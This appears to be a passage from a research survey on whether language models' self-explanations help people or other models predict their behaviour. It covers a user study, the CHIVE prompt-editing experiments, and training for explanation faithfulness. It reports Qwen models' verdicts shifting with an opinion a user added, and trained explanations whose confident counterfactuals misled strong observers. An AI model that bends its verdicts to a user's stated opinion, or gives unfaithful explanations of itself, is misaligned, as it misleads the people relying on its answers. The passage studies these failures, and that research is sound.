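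Explanations helped people less than they helped language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be changed to ask about a sports car. Explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700, which may be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants made their predictions without explanations first, so some of this increase may have come from seeing the question a second time.

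Hong and Roth also used language models as observers. Explanations raised a stronger model's accuracy by about 15 points and a weaker one's by about 31. But these gains are a poor predictor of gains for people, because on the questions that people had also answered, the language model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Testing claims about what changes a model's behaviour

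A claim that part of the prompt caused a model's behaviour can be tested more directly by editing that part and counting how often the behaviour recurs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated such experiments in a system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses to a prompt, and a second language model looks for unexpected behaviour and proposes causes. The second model then edits the prompt to test each cause, collecting another 30 responses after each edit.

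In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a line of code that picks a random number from 2 to 11, giving the range as 2 to 9. The code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggest the limits of a range. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt, but in only one of 30 after CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and they leave out everything in between. This makes sense because, with 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so a measured change of 30 could easily reflect a real one of 15 or 45. But it also means that the test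 omits moderate effects, which may be the hardest to predict.

Claude Opus 4.8 read Gemma's responses and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. It rated a random true claim above a random false one about 81% of the time. Three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions did not improve on this. Their descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect.

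Models did badly when asked to predict their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues showed two Qwen models accounts of personal disputes to which a user had added an opinion, and asked whether their verdicts would change if the opinion were removed. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, always answered yes and the larger, with 397 billion, always answered no, so neither could distinguish cases where the opinion affected its verdict from cases where it didn't.

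After training on tens of thousands of tested claims, the smaller model answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9% of those where it hadn't. Even after training, the larger model answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. The smaller model's improvement doesn't seem to depend on special access to its own workings, because a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well.

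*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding explanations that mention the factors that flip a decision and omit those that don't. Rewards based on tested flips may be safer than training on finished explanations. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to state the causes that CHIVE had found, the new explanations helped weak observers predict the models' behaviour but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific counterfactuals were often wrong.
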